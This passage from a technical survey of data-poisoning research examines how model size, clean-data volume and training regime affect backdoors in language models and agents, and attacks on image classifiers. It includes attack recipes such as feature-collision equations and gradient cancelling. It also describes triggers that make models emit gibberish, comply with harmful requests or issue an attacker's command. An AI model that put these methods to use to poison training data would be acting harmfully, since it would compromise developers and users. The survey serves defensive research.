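B stands for billion parameters. Within the two Qwen families, success mostly rose with size, though it fell slightly between the two largest Qwen-2 models. The difference was small in Llama 3, whose two models also come from different releases. In Gemma-2, success fell with size, as it did in Bowen and colleagues' experiments, but by less than three percentage points. Mistral and Yi had the lowest averages of the models with 7 billion parameters or more, and they lower the results in the middle of the size range.

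Sun and colleagues measured the effect of size with a rank correlation over 864 attacks on all three tasks. After they adjusted for the design of the attack, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. But a correlation across individual attacks can be small even if size has a real effect, as long as other factors cause more of the variation in success. Across the 12 model averages in the table, the rank correlation is about 0.44, which is also not statistically significant because 12 models are too few. The results are therefore compatible with no effect and with a moderate one.

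The attacker's choices affected success more than model size did. Attack success averaged 36% on the four smallest models and 50% on the two largest. For attacks that inserted one fixed word or name, using it five times in each poisoned example instead of once raised average success from 26.0% to 57.7%. Longer poisoned answers lowered success. When the fixed word or name appeared once, success fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers.

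The experiment also gives evidence on whether large models store poison as isolated exceptions. In one version, the 10 poisoned examples contained seven different years, and the attacker wanted the model to insert any year from a certain period. On average, the poisoned models produced 39 different years, 82% of which had not appeared in the poison, so the models had learned a general rule. They generalised much less with names of people, where they mostly repeated the few they had seen.

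### Pretraining with more clean text for larger models

Fine-tuning sweeps use the same data for every model. Souly and colleagues instead increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how the share of poison falls as the amount of clean text grows. For comparison, the last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the text, a rate used in earlier pretraining experiments.

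| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size they tested. If success depended on the poisoning rate, an attacker would need nearly 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

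The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output on 300 prompts. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, so it is very high for gibberish. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 for all models by the end of training.

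The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. After the same fraction of training, the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. Their perplexity had risen by similar amounts, especially with 500 poisoned documents. This supports the view that a model learns this backdoor after a certain number of exposures, however much clean text comes in between.

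However, the experiment locates the threshold only roughly. The attack succeeded at 250 and failed at 100, so the number needed lies between those numbers. It could be 240 for one model size and 110 for another, and the experiment would not show the difference. The paper's title calls the number "near-constant", which fits this evidence better than "constant".

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can also depend on how they are spread across batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each update to its parameters. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the number of poisoned examples in each batch. When batches contained a high proportion of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suggest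 that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them. They expect such dense batches to be rare in realistic attacks.

### Pretraining every size on the same text

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The attack succeeded if the agent issued the attacker's command when it encountered a trigger.

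The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request. The rare trigger was a sequence of characters that does not appear in normal text.

Hu and colleagues' main measure, Pass@32, counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 answers contains the attacker's command. The answers can differ because language models generate text partly at random. This measure is generous to the attacker. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of containing the command, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure suits agents, which may encounter a trigger many times, because the attacker needs only one success. They also reported the share of individual answers that contained the command.

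The table gives averages for three training runs after all later training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
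| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

With the ordinary trigger, attack success rose steeply with model size by both measures. Results varied widely between training runs of the same model size, and those for the two smaller models overlapped. But the attack was more successful in all three 4-billion-parameter runs than in any of the six smaller ones. If size made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 84.

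The attack succeeded much less often with the rare trigger. Average success still rose with size, but even the largest model issued the command in fewer than 2% of its answers, and its worst run scored below the best run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When Hu and colleagues used a different style of poisoned document with the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 for the largest model was only 3.2%. The 92.7% figure therefore applies only to one combination of trigger and poison.

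At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, these runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents, based on Hu and colleagues' figure of 2,500 documents for a rate of 0.0005%. They also tested smaller amounts on the largest model with the rare trigger. In single training runs, Pass@32 fell from 20.0% at the 0.1% rate to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher score with fewer documents to chance.

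The sweep does not show at which stage of training size helps. The models learned the association during pretraining, but most of the successful attacks worked only after the next stage of training had taught the models the format of conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. If so, the results reflect how well models retain the poison as well as how easily they learn it.

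### Constant numbers and rising vulnerability

Let s(N, P, C) be the success of an attack on a model with N parameters trained on P poisoned examples and an amount C of clean data. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable means s increases with N while P and C stay fixed. The claim that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough means that, for some fixed P, s stays high as N and C grow together.

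| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Size | Poisoned and clean data | Success usually rose with size, but fell in Gemma-2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Size | Poisoned and clean data | No consistent relationship |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | Size | Poisoned and clean data | Success rose |
| Souly and colleagues, main runs | Size and clean data together | Poison count | Success was similar |
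| Souly and colleagues, further runs | Clean data | Size and poison count | Success was similar |

Only an experiment that keeps the data fixed can directly support the claim about vulnerability. If attack success stays flat when the model and the clean data grow together, it may be that neither matters, or that more clean data weakens the attack and a larger model offsets this. For example, if doubling the clean data lowered success by 10 percentage points and doubling the model raised it by 10, success would stay flat when both doubled but rise when only the model grew.

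Souly and colleagues recognise this, arguing that their results fit those of Bowen and colleagues and may point to greater vulnerability in larger models, provided that extra clean data weakens the attack at least slightly. Their experiments found little sign of such weakening. The attack remained about as effective when they halved or doubled the training text for their two smallest models. The amount of clean data also made little difference when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. If clean data barely matters, a flat result across model sizes implies that size barely matters either, at least for these backdoors and within the precision of the experiments.

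The steep rise that Hu and colleagues found does not show that a constant number of documents suffices either. They also tested a constant number directly, giving each model a corpus in proportion to its size. With 250 poisoned documents, all five runs, across all three sizes, had a success rate of zero. With 50,000 and the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle figure is higher than in any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs in the main experiment, which used about ten times as much poison. These were single runs, so chance probably affected the results a lot, but they show neither a constant success rate nor a steady rise with model size.

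A constant poison count still makes large training sets more practical to attack, as Souly and colleagues stress. A bigger collection of web text offers more places to plant documents, while the number the attacker needs hardly changes. This advantage comes from the volume of data, so a small model trained on the same collection would be exposed too.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because their attacks aimed for different behaviours. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish, a crude change, during pretraining. Hu and colleagues required the model to produce a particular command in a realistic task after several further stages of training. A constant number of documents may be enough for both behaviours, with a much larger constant for the harder one, but Hu and colleagues' smaller runs do not establish such a constant.

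The poisoned documents also differed in length between the two studies. The rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per poisoned document, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. Their 250 documents therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the 420,000 that were enough in the gibberish experiment. Their 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, yet Pass@32 for the largest model after all later training was only 1.4%, or 1.7% when the rare trigger was placed at a random point in the request. Document length therefore does not explain the whole difference.

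Model families differ in more than size. Gemma-2 did not follow the usual trend in either fine-tuning sweep, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the gap between Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B was larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen-2 models. Bowen and colleagues' regression has a separate intercept for each series but one slope for all of them. Sun and colleagues calculate a correlation across families, which can hide a trend within several of them.

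Details of training can also change which models look vulnerable. In most of their runs, Sun and colleagues measured the model's error only on the answers in the training data, not on the instructions. When they included the instructions, average success fell from 38.6% to 17.7% over the three models they tested, but the effect was very uneven:

| Model | Error measured on answers only | Error measured on instructions and answers |
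|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |

The Qwen model was slightly more vulnerable than the Gemma model under the first method, but the Gemma model was about six times as vulnerable as the Qwen model under the second. The two models are similar in size, so this comparison is between model families, but a size trend could depend just as much on the choice of method.

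The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, raises a similar concern. Bowen and colleagues used one rate for all their open models, as did Sun and colleagues in their LoRA runs and Hu and colleagues in pretraining. But the best learning rate usually falls as models grow. A rate that suits a small model may change a large one more strongly and so make it learn the poison faster, an effect that would disappear if the developer tuned the rate for each model. None of the three groups tested this by tuning the rate for each size in these sweeps.

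Training every model on the same amount of text creates another imbalance. In the main runs of Hu and colleagues, the smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25. Keeping the data fixed is the right way to isolate size, but it meant the smallest model trained on far more text than is usual for its size, while the largest trained on close to the usual amount. How this affects a backdoor is unknown.

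The experiments also use different measures, so their results could show different trends even if the underlying effect of size were the same. Pass@32 turns a small chance per answer into a much larger figure and levels off near 100%. Perplexity shows that a model is writing gibberish, but once the text is unreadable, a further increase is weak evidence of how easily the model learned the backdoor. The scores used by Bowen and colleagues combine willingness to misbehave with the quality of the result.

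### From generated text to classifiers

The finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough carries over best to backdoors, because it agrees with Manoj and Blum's theory and Carlini and Terzis's image experiments. In all three cases, clean data rarely contains the trigger, so it does not contradict the poisoned examples.

In a subpopulation attack on a classifier, by contrast, the clean examples in the subgroup contradict the poisoned ones. To the extent that the classifier relies on the subgroup's own examples, 250 poisoned examples would have less effect as the data grew.

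The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and for every poisoned example they included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The clean data they then added, up to 100,000 examples, consisted of harmless instructions, so the ratio of compliance to refusal among the harmful requests stayed the same. Sun and colleagues likewise put no clean examples of the target task into the fine-tuning data, so only the 10 poisoned examples showed the model how to perform it. An attacker who wants to change how a classifier treats a well-represented subgroup has to overcome many more clean examples that contradict the poisoned ones.

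The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable applies less well to classifiers. Bowen and colleagues excluded label flipping because it applies mainly to classifiers, and they say it is unclear whether their trend extends to language models that classify. The behaviours tested in generated text also require skills that a classifier does not need, such as writing a persuasive answer or a working command. A small model may lack these skills even if it has learned from the poisoned data, but it can output a wrong label as easily as a large model can.

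Classifiers also normally give the same answer each time they see the same input, so they have no equivalent of drawing 32 answers and counting one success. The single-answer figures of Hu and colleagues are therefore the better comparison. Even these are not equivalent to a classifier's error rates, because an agent could have produced many other commands, while a classifier with two classes has only one wrong answer.

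Wan and colleagues' sentiment experiment avoids most of these difficulties because the models had to choose between positive and negative. It suggests that a text classifier can become easier to poison between 770 million and 3 billion parameters. But it covers only three sizes from one model family, and the attack was too strong to show what happens beyond 3 billion. The label-flipping experiments on BERT-class classifiers stop at 66 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the smallest Tk-Instruct model. An experiment spanning both ranges would have to flip labels within the same subgroups at every model size, including at ratios below 1, where the correct labels are still in the majority.

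## Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

A developer who downloads a clean pretrained network still has to train it on task data, which an attacker may have poisoned. Good pretrained features let a classifier learn from fewer clean examples, which under the Lethal Dose Conjecture would raise the amount of poison the best defence can withstand. But if the network is public, the attacker can study it in advance, and if the developer freezes it, its features will not change during training. Results differ between attacks in experiments published between 2018 and 2024, which mostly used networks that are small by current standards.

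### One poisoned image against a frozen network

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, the recipe described earlier for giving a frog picture b almost the same features as an aeroplane picture t. The search for the poisoned picture x starts at x = b and alternates between two steps:

x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

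x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

The gradient step changes the pixels so that the features f(x) move towards the target's, and λ sets the size of the change. The averaging step then moves the picture back towards the original frog, and a larger β moves it further. If λβ is 0.25, for example, the result is 80% the changed picture and 20% the original.

To test the attack, Shafahi and colleagues froze InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a new last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. In each of 1,099 trials, they added one poisoned picture to the training data, aimed at a different test picture. The attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and overall test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded in 57% of trials on the same task.

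The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could classify all of them correctly, including the poisoned one. Because the features were fixed, training fitted the poisoned picture by rotating the decision boundary, by 23 degrees on average, which put the neighbouring target on the wrong side. Shafahi and colleagues caution that transfer learning does not generally allow a 100% success rate. The result here depended on the number of weights in the last layer relative to the number of training examples. A larger extractor that produces more features would add weights to that layer, so switching to one without collecting more data might make this attack easier, though Shafahi and colleagues did not test that.

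A later attack called convex polytope comes closer to guaranteeing success. The attacker makes several poisoned pictures x₁ to xₖ whose features average out to the target's:

f(t) = c₁f(x₁) + … + cₖf(xₖ),

where the weights c are not negative and add up to 1. The last layer computes a linear score for each class, so the target's scores are the same weighted average of the poisoned pictures' scores. If every poisoned picture scores higher for "frog" than for any other class, so does the target. A last layer that fits all the poison must therefore misclassify the target, provided that the average is exact and the features stay fixed.

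### When every layer trains

Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a small version of the AlexNet image network on CIFAR-10, this time training every layer. Although they call this "end-to-end training", it was full fine-tuning rather than training from scratch, because the network started from weights already trained on clean CIFAR-10 data.

An attack using a single poisoned frog image failed. Training adjusted the early layers until the image's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target aeroplane's features stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. The decision boundary hardly changed. Feature collision exploits an imperfection in the features, and training on the poisoned image corrects that imperfection when all the layers can change.

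To prevent this, the researchers overlaid a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, on each picture before optimising it, and used up to 70 pictures made from different originals. The network then had to find features that separated the target from all of them. With 50 poisoned pictures, the network classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. With aeroplanes as targets and 50 poisoned pictures made from frogs, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on random targets and 70% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified least confidently. The attack failed when any one of the overlay, the optimisation or the variety of originals was left out.

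The attack used one poisoned picture when the features were frozen and 50 under full fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that full fine-tuning is much safer, because the two experiments also used different networks, tasks and amounts of data. The poisoning rate less than doubled, from 0.06% (one picture among 1,801) to 0.1% (50 among about 50,000). The more informative result is that the same recipe moved the decision boundary when the features were frozen but moved the target's features under full fine-tuning, which shows why an attack designed for frozen features can fail when they are trained.

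### Known and unknown networks

An attacker needs the extractor f to use feature collision, so the attack's success depends on what the attacker knows and how the developer trains. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark partly separates these two factors. In its transfer tests, the developer freezes a network pretrained on other images and trains a last layer. The attacker has either that exact network or one of a different design. In the remaining tests, the developer trains from scratch, so nobody can know the final parameters in advance. The attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255.

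The benchmark covers four targeted attacks and two backdoors. Bullseye polytope is a refinement of convex polytope. Witches' Brew chooses poison that pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: frozen, known | CIFAR-10: frozen, unknown | CIFAR-10: scratch | TinyImageNet: frozen, known | TinyImageNet: frozen, unknown | TinyImageNet: scratch |
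|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues also report a second set of figures for the CIFAR-10 transfer tests. These are lower for every attack except bullseye polytope. For example, the figure for feature collision is 16% instead of 22%.

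Bullseye polytope nearly always worked when the attacker had the developer's frozen network, but its success rate fell to about 10% when the developer used a different one. Freezing a network is therefore most dangerous when the attacker knows which network it is. On TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded more often against a network trained from scratch (44%) than against an unknown frozen one (10.5%), but only the network trained from scratch had the same design as the attacker's, VGG-16. The 44% comes from only 25 trials, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points.

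On CIFAR-10, the tests from scratch used twenty times as much data and poison as the transfer tests. A further experiment in the same paper allows a fairer comparison, because it repeated the transfer test with the full 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Feature collision succeeded in 18% of trials on the known network, a ResNet-18, but in none of 100 trials on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. For convex polytope, the figures were 4% and 0%, a difference too small to be conclusive. Because the architecture, poison count and amount of task data all match, the feature collision result is good evidence that a known frozen network is an easier target for that attack than a network trained from scratch.

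Feature collision's low scores against networks trained from scratch do not show that training from scratch is safe. The scores are low partly because the attack was designed for other conditions. Witches' Brew, which was designed for networks whose features change during training, succeeded in 45% of trials on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG-11. Huang and colleagues also designed their attack for changing features, and claimed the first successful clean-label poisoning of networks trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run Witches' Brew on frozen networks, so their benchmark cannot compare frozen networks with those trained from scratch using an attack that suits both.

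Keeping the network secret is also weak protection against an attacker who can poison many images. When the attacker could alter 250 of the 2,500 task images in the standard transfer test, feature collision succeeded 17% of the time against unknown networks, and optimising the poison on several architectures at once raised this to 69%. Poisoning a tenth of the training set may be hard in practice, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that no single website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

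### Pretraining on other data

In early tests of poisoning attacks on transfer learning, researchers often pretrained and fine-tuned a network on the same images. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead used a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, then trained it on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. Three of the four attacks they tested succeeded less often, and they suggest that transfer learning between different datasets may be less vulnerable than the original papers implied.

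Much of that fall has another explanation, because the original setups for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor used versions of AlexNet. In a separate test, the researchers kept each original setup but changed the network to ResNet-18:

| Attack | Original setup | ResNet-18, original data | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 16% |
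| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 25% |

Changing the architecture alone almost completely defeated feature collision. When the architecture was the same, pretraining on different data did not lower the success of any of these attacks, and it raised the success of feature collision and convex polytope by more than chance would easily explain. The two sets of ResNets may have differed in other training details, so the increase is weak evidence that unfamiliar task data help the attacker. But the results do not suggest that separate pretraining data protect the developer.

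### The same poisoning rate on larger datasets

Comparisons between regimes are also sensitive to the amount of task data, since developers usually fine-tune on small datasets and train from scratch on large ones. The test mentioned earlier, in which Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1%, shows how much this can matter. Each attack kept its original setup, so the regimes differed between attacks:

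| Training images (poisoned) | Feature collision, full fine-tuning | Convex polytope, last-layer training | Hidden-trigger backdoor, last-layer training | Clean-label backdoor, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5) | 46% | 100% | 26% | 6% |
| 2,500 (25) | 67% | 98% | 43% | 2% |
| 5,000 (50) | 63% | 88% | 50% | 10% |
| 10,000 (100) | 72% | 82% | 55% | 4% |
| 20,000 (200) | 76% | 76% | 56% | 4% |
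| 30,000 (300) | 72% | 55% | 59% | 30% |
| 40,000 (400) | 80% | 43% | 62% | 68% |
| 50,000 (500) | 78% | 26% | 53% | 92% |

With 500 images, convex polytope looks by far the most dangerous attack and the clean-label backdoor looks harmless, but the order is reversed with 50,000. A researcher who compared last-layer training with training from scratch on equally small datasets would conclude that pretraining is a serious risk, but could reach the opposite conclusion on the full dataset.

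The convex polytope attack's lower success on larger datasets may be related to how much the last layer can fit. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a last layer for ten classes has 5,120 weights. Below about 5,000 images, the layer has enough weights to fit the whole training set, including all the poison, and the attack almost always works. Above that, the layer may not fit every poisoned image, and the attack fails more often. This explanation would match the calculation that Shafahi and colleagues made for dogs and fish, but the experiment was not designed to test it. The number of poisoned images also grew, which may have made the optimisation harder.

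The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 4% to 92% as the number of poisoned images rose from 200 to 500. The attack may need a minimum number of poisoned images, or it may need a network trained on enough data to learn its task well. The experiment does not show which, because the training set grew along with the number of poisoned images. Results also varied by attack when only the last layer was trained, with convex polytope becoming less successful and the hidden-trigger backdoor mostly becoming more successful.

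### Subpopulation attacks under three regimes

A subpopulation attack with flipped labels needs no knowledge of the features, so it avoids some of these difficulties. Jagielski and colleagues ran such attacks on photographs (CIFAR-10), faces classified by gender (UTKFace), film reviews (IMDB) and census records (Adult). The attacker trained a stand-in model on separate data, used its features to divide the data into 100 clusters, and added mislabelled examples from one cluster to the training set.

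The table averages the results over the five clusters that suffered most. Collateral damage is in percentage points:

| Data and model | Training | Poison count at α = 1 | Target damage at α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Collateral damage at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | From scratch | 121 | 0.163 | 0.327 | 0.480 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Full fine-tuning | 181 | 0.294 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 1.3 |
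| UTKFace, VGG-16 | Last layer | 48 | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.335 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16 | Full fine-tuning | 38 | 0.244 | 0.385 | 0.432 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, BERT | Last block and last layer | 171 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.061 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, BERT | Full fine-tuning | 136 | 0.035 | 0.129 | 0.303 | 0.5 |
| Adult, network with 10 hidden nodes | From scratch | 45 | 0.191 | 0.343 | 0.367 | 1.4 |

On each dataset with two models, full fine-tuning led to more target damage. Jagielski and colleagues describe this as a difference between small and large models, and suggest that larger models learn boundaries more specific to each subgroup. But on UTKFace and IMDB, the "small" and "large" models are the same network trained in different ways, so those results concern capacity, not model size. On CIFAR-10, the two models differ in architecture, size, pretraining and training regime, any of which could explain the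 higher damage to VGG-16. The study never compares training from scratch with fine-tuning on the same architecture, and it tests only one model on Adult.

Clean accuracy complicates the face results further. The fully fine-tuned network classified 96.3% of clean test faces correctly and the last-layer version 84.6%. Jagielski and colleagues do not give clean accuracy for each cluster, but if the attacked clusters started at these overall levels, accuracy after poisoning would be:

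| UTKFace, VGG-16 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 75.2% | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.9% | 57.8% | 53.1% |

On this estimate, full fine-tuning leaves accuracy on the subgroup clearly lower only at α = 1. At α = 2, the two networks end up about equally inaccurate, although one lost more accuracy from its starting point. The result for film reviews is firmer because the two BERT models started only 2.4 points apart. At α = 2, the fully fine-tuned model lost five times as much accuracy on its worst clusters as the other model did.

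On UTKFace at α = 1, full fine-tuning nearly tripled the target damage compared with last-layer training and raised collateral damage almost tenfold, from 0.3 to 2.9 points. The rise in collateral damage suggests that the extra capacity did more than let the network treat each subgroup separately, since that alone should have protected other faces better. A developer who monitors overall accuracy would be slightly more likely to notice the attack on the fully fine-tuned network.

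### How the choice of attack affects the ranking

The clusters depend on the stand-in model. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the fully fine-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 using clusters from a different network, ResNet-50, average damage at α = 1 fell from 0.616 to 0.157. That fall is larger than the gap between VGG-16 and the network trained from scratch. Each row in the main table also averages that model's five worst clusters, so the two models on a dataset may have faced different attacks. Part of the difference between fine-tuning and training from scratch could therefore reflect how well the clusters suited each model.

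Stronger poison changes the picture again. On ten subgroups of UTKFace, the researchers compared plain label flipping with two ways of optimising the pixels of the poisoned faces. Influence functions estimate how a small change to a training example would alter the trained model's errors. Gradient optimisation is a cheaper approximation. At α = 1, average target damage was:

| Poison | Last-layer training | Full fine-tuning |
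|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.084 | 0.235 |
| Gradient optimisation | 0.155 | 0.182 |
| Influence functions | 0.386 | too slow to run |

The last-layer model suffers more damage than the fully fine-tuned one when each faces the best poison available for it, although it seems almost three times as robust under label flipping. Optimising the pixels helps against a frozen network for much the same reason that feature collision does. Only a small layer changes, so the attacker can calculate what the training will do. For the fully trained network, the attacker's approximation of training failed, which made the attack weaker than plain label flipping.

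Computing time limits this advantage. Influence functions took an average of 5.4 hours per attack on the last-layer model, against about 40 seconds for gradient optimisation, and would have needed more than a day on the fully fine-tuned model. A faster or more accurate method might show that full fine-tuning is more vulnerable too, which would restore the original ranking. Last-layer training protects a subgroup from an attacker who can only flip labels, but the current evidence does not show that it does so when the attacker can also optimise the inputs.

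### Availability attacks on frozen features

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, asked whether an attacker can lower the overall accuracy of a classifier built on a frozen, trustworthy network. The task was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 clean images. Their strongest method, gradient cancelling, begins by choosing bad parameters ŵ for the last layer. It then makes poison that satisfies

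∇L(clean data; ŵ) + ∇L(poison; ŵ) = 0,

where L is the training loss and its gradient shows how training would change the parameters. At ŵ, the effect of the poison exactly cancels that of the clean data, so training stops there. With a frozen extractor and the usual loss, the last layer's training problem is convex, meaning that any point where the gradient vanishes is a minimum. A full network can have many such points, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

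The attack works extremely well if the attacker can insert features directly. With 1,500 poisoned examples, it cut accuracy by about 37 percentage points on one network. But an attacker normally has to supply images, and it is hard to find realistic images that produce the required features. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried feature matching, which works out the poisoned features and then searches for images that come close to them, much as feature collision does. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 1,500 poisoned images:

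| Attack | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no limits on the image | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient cancelling, realistic images | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | not needed | 7.2 |

Without limits, the poisoned images were noise with pixel values 100 to 290 times the normal range, which a simple check would catch. Requiring realistic images removed most of the attack's damage. Lu and colleagues report that the same requirement had weakened their attack by only about 10 points on networks trained end to end, compared with 27 points on the frozen ResNet-18, so freezing the extractor helped the defender against this attack.

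This is the reverse of the feature collision result, probably because the two attacks need different features. A targeted attack like feature collision copies the features of a real photograph, so at least one natural image is known to produce them. An availability attack needs features that shift the whole decision boundary, and there may be no natural image that produces them.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a frozen network is more vulnerable when the task data differ from the pretraining data. Every attack in the table did more damage to the ImageNet network, but that network was also larger, used another pretraining method and produced 2,048 features instead of 512, so its last layer had four times as many weights to corrupt. Abnormal images also accounted for most of the largest gap between the networks. About 12% of the images that feature matching produced for the ImageNet network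 had abnormally large pixel values, and when the researchers removed them, the damage fell from 21.5 points to 7.2, close to the 6.3 points on the other network. The small remaining disadvantage for the ImageNet network may or may not come from the change of domain.

### When linear classifiers resist

Last-layer training fits a linear classifier to fixed features, so the theory of linear classifiers applies to it. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested four leading availability attacks on a linear SVM. The attacks performed about equally well on most datasets, but some datasets were much more vulnerable than others. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s, by about 9 points on pictures of dogs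 and fish, and by more than 30 points on the Enron e-mail collection.

They proved for simplified data that a linear classifier resists such attacks when the classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can place poison only within a small region. The last condition matters because the SVM's loss on a misclassified example x with label y is 1 − y(w·x + b), leaving aside the penalty on large weights, so the example contributes to the gradient for the weights w in proportion to the length of x. One poisoned example at distance 100 from the origin contributes as much as 100 examples at distance 1 in the same direction. This fits what Lu and colleagues saw when they removed the limits on the images.

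Pretrained features that separate the classes cleanly should help against availability attacks, which is broadly consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. That conjecture depends on how many clean examples the best learner needs. Suya and colleagues point out that this number is usually unknown, whereas a developer can estimate the separation and spread of the classes.

Good separation between classes does not protect a single input to the same degree as it protects overall accuracy. In classifying dogs and fish, 3% poison raised the overall error by about 9 points, but Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poisoned picture among 1,801 to control the answer for any chosen target. The decision boundary can rotate enough to change the label of one picture without changing the labels of many others.

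### Altering the whole training set

Lu and colleagues also provide the only comparison among these studies that places training from scratch, full fine-tuning and last-layer training side by side. The attack, known as unlearnable examples, adds faint noise to every training image. The noise predicts the label, so a network can learn to rely on it instead of the content of the picture, and then fails on clean images. The table gives test accuracy before and after the attack:

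| Training | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 94.8% → 19.9% | 94.4% → 18.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.2% → 68.8% | 95.1% → 66.1% |
| Last layer | 89.7% → 82.2% | 93.0% → 85.2% |

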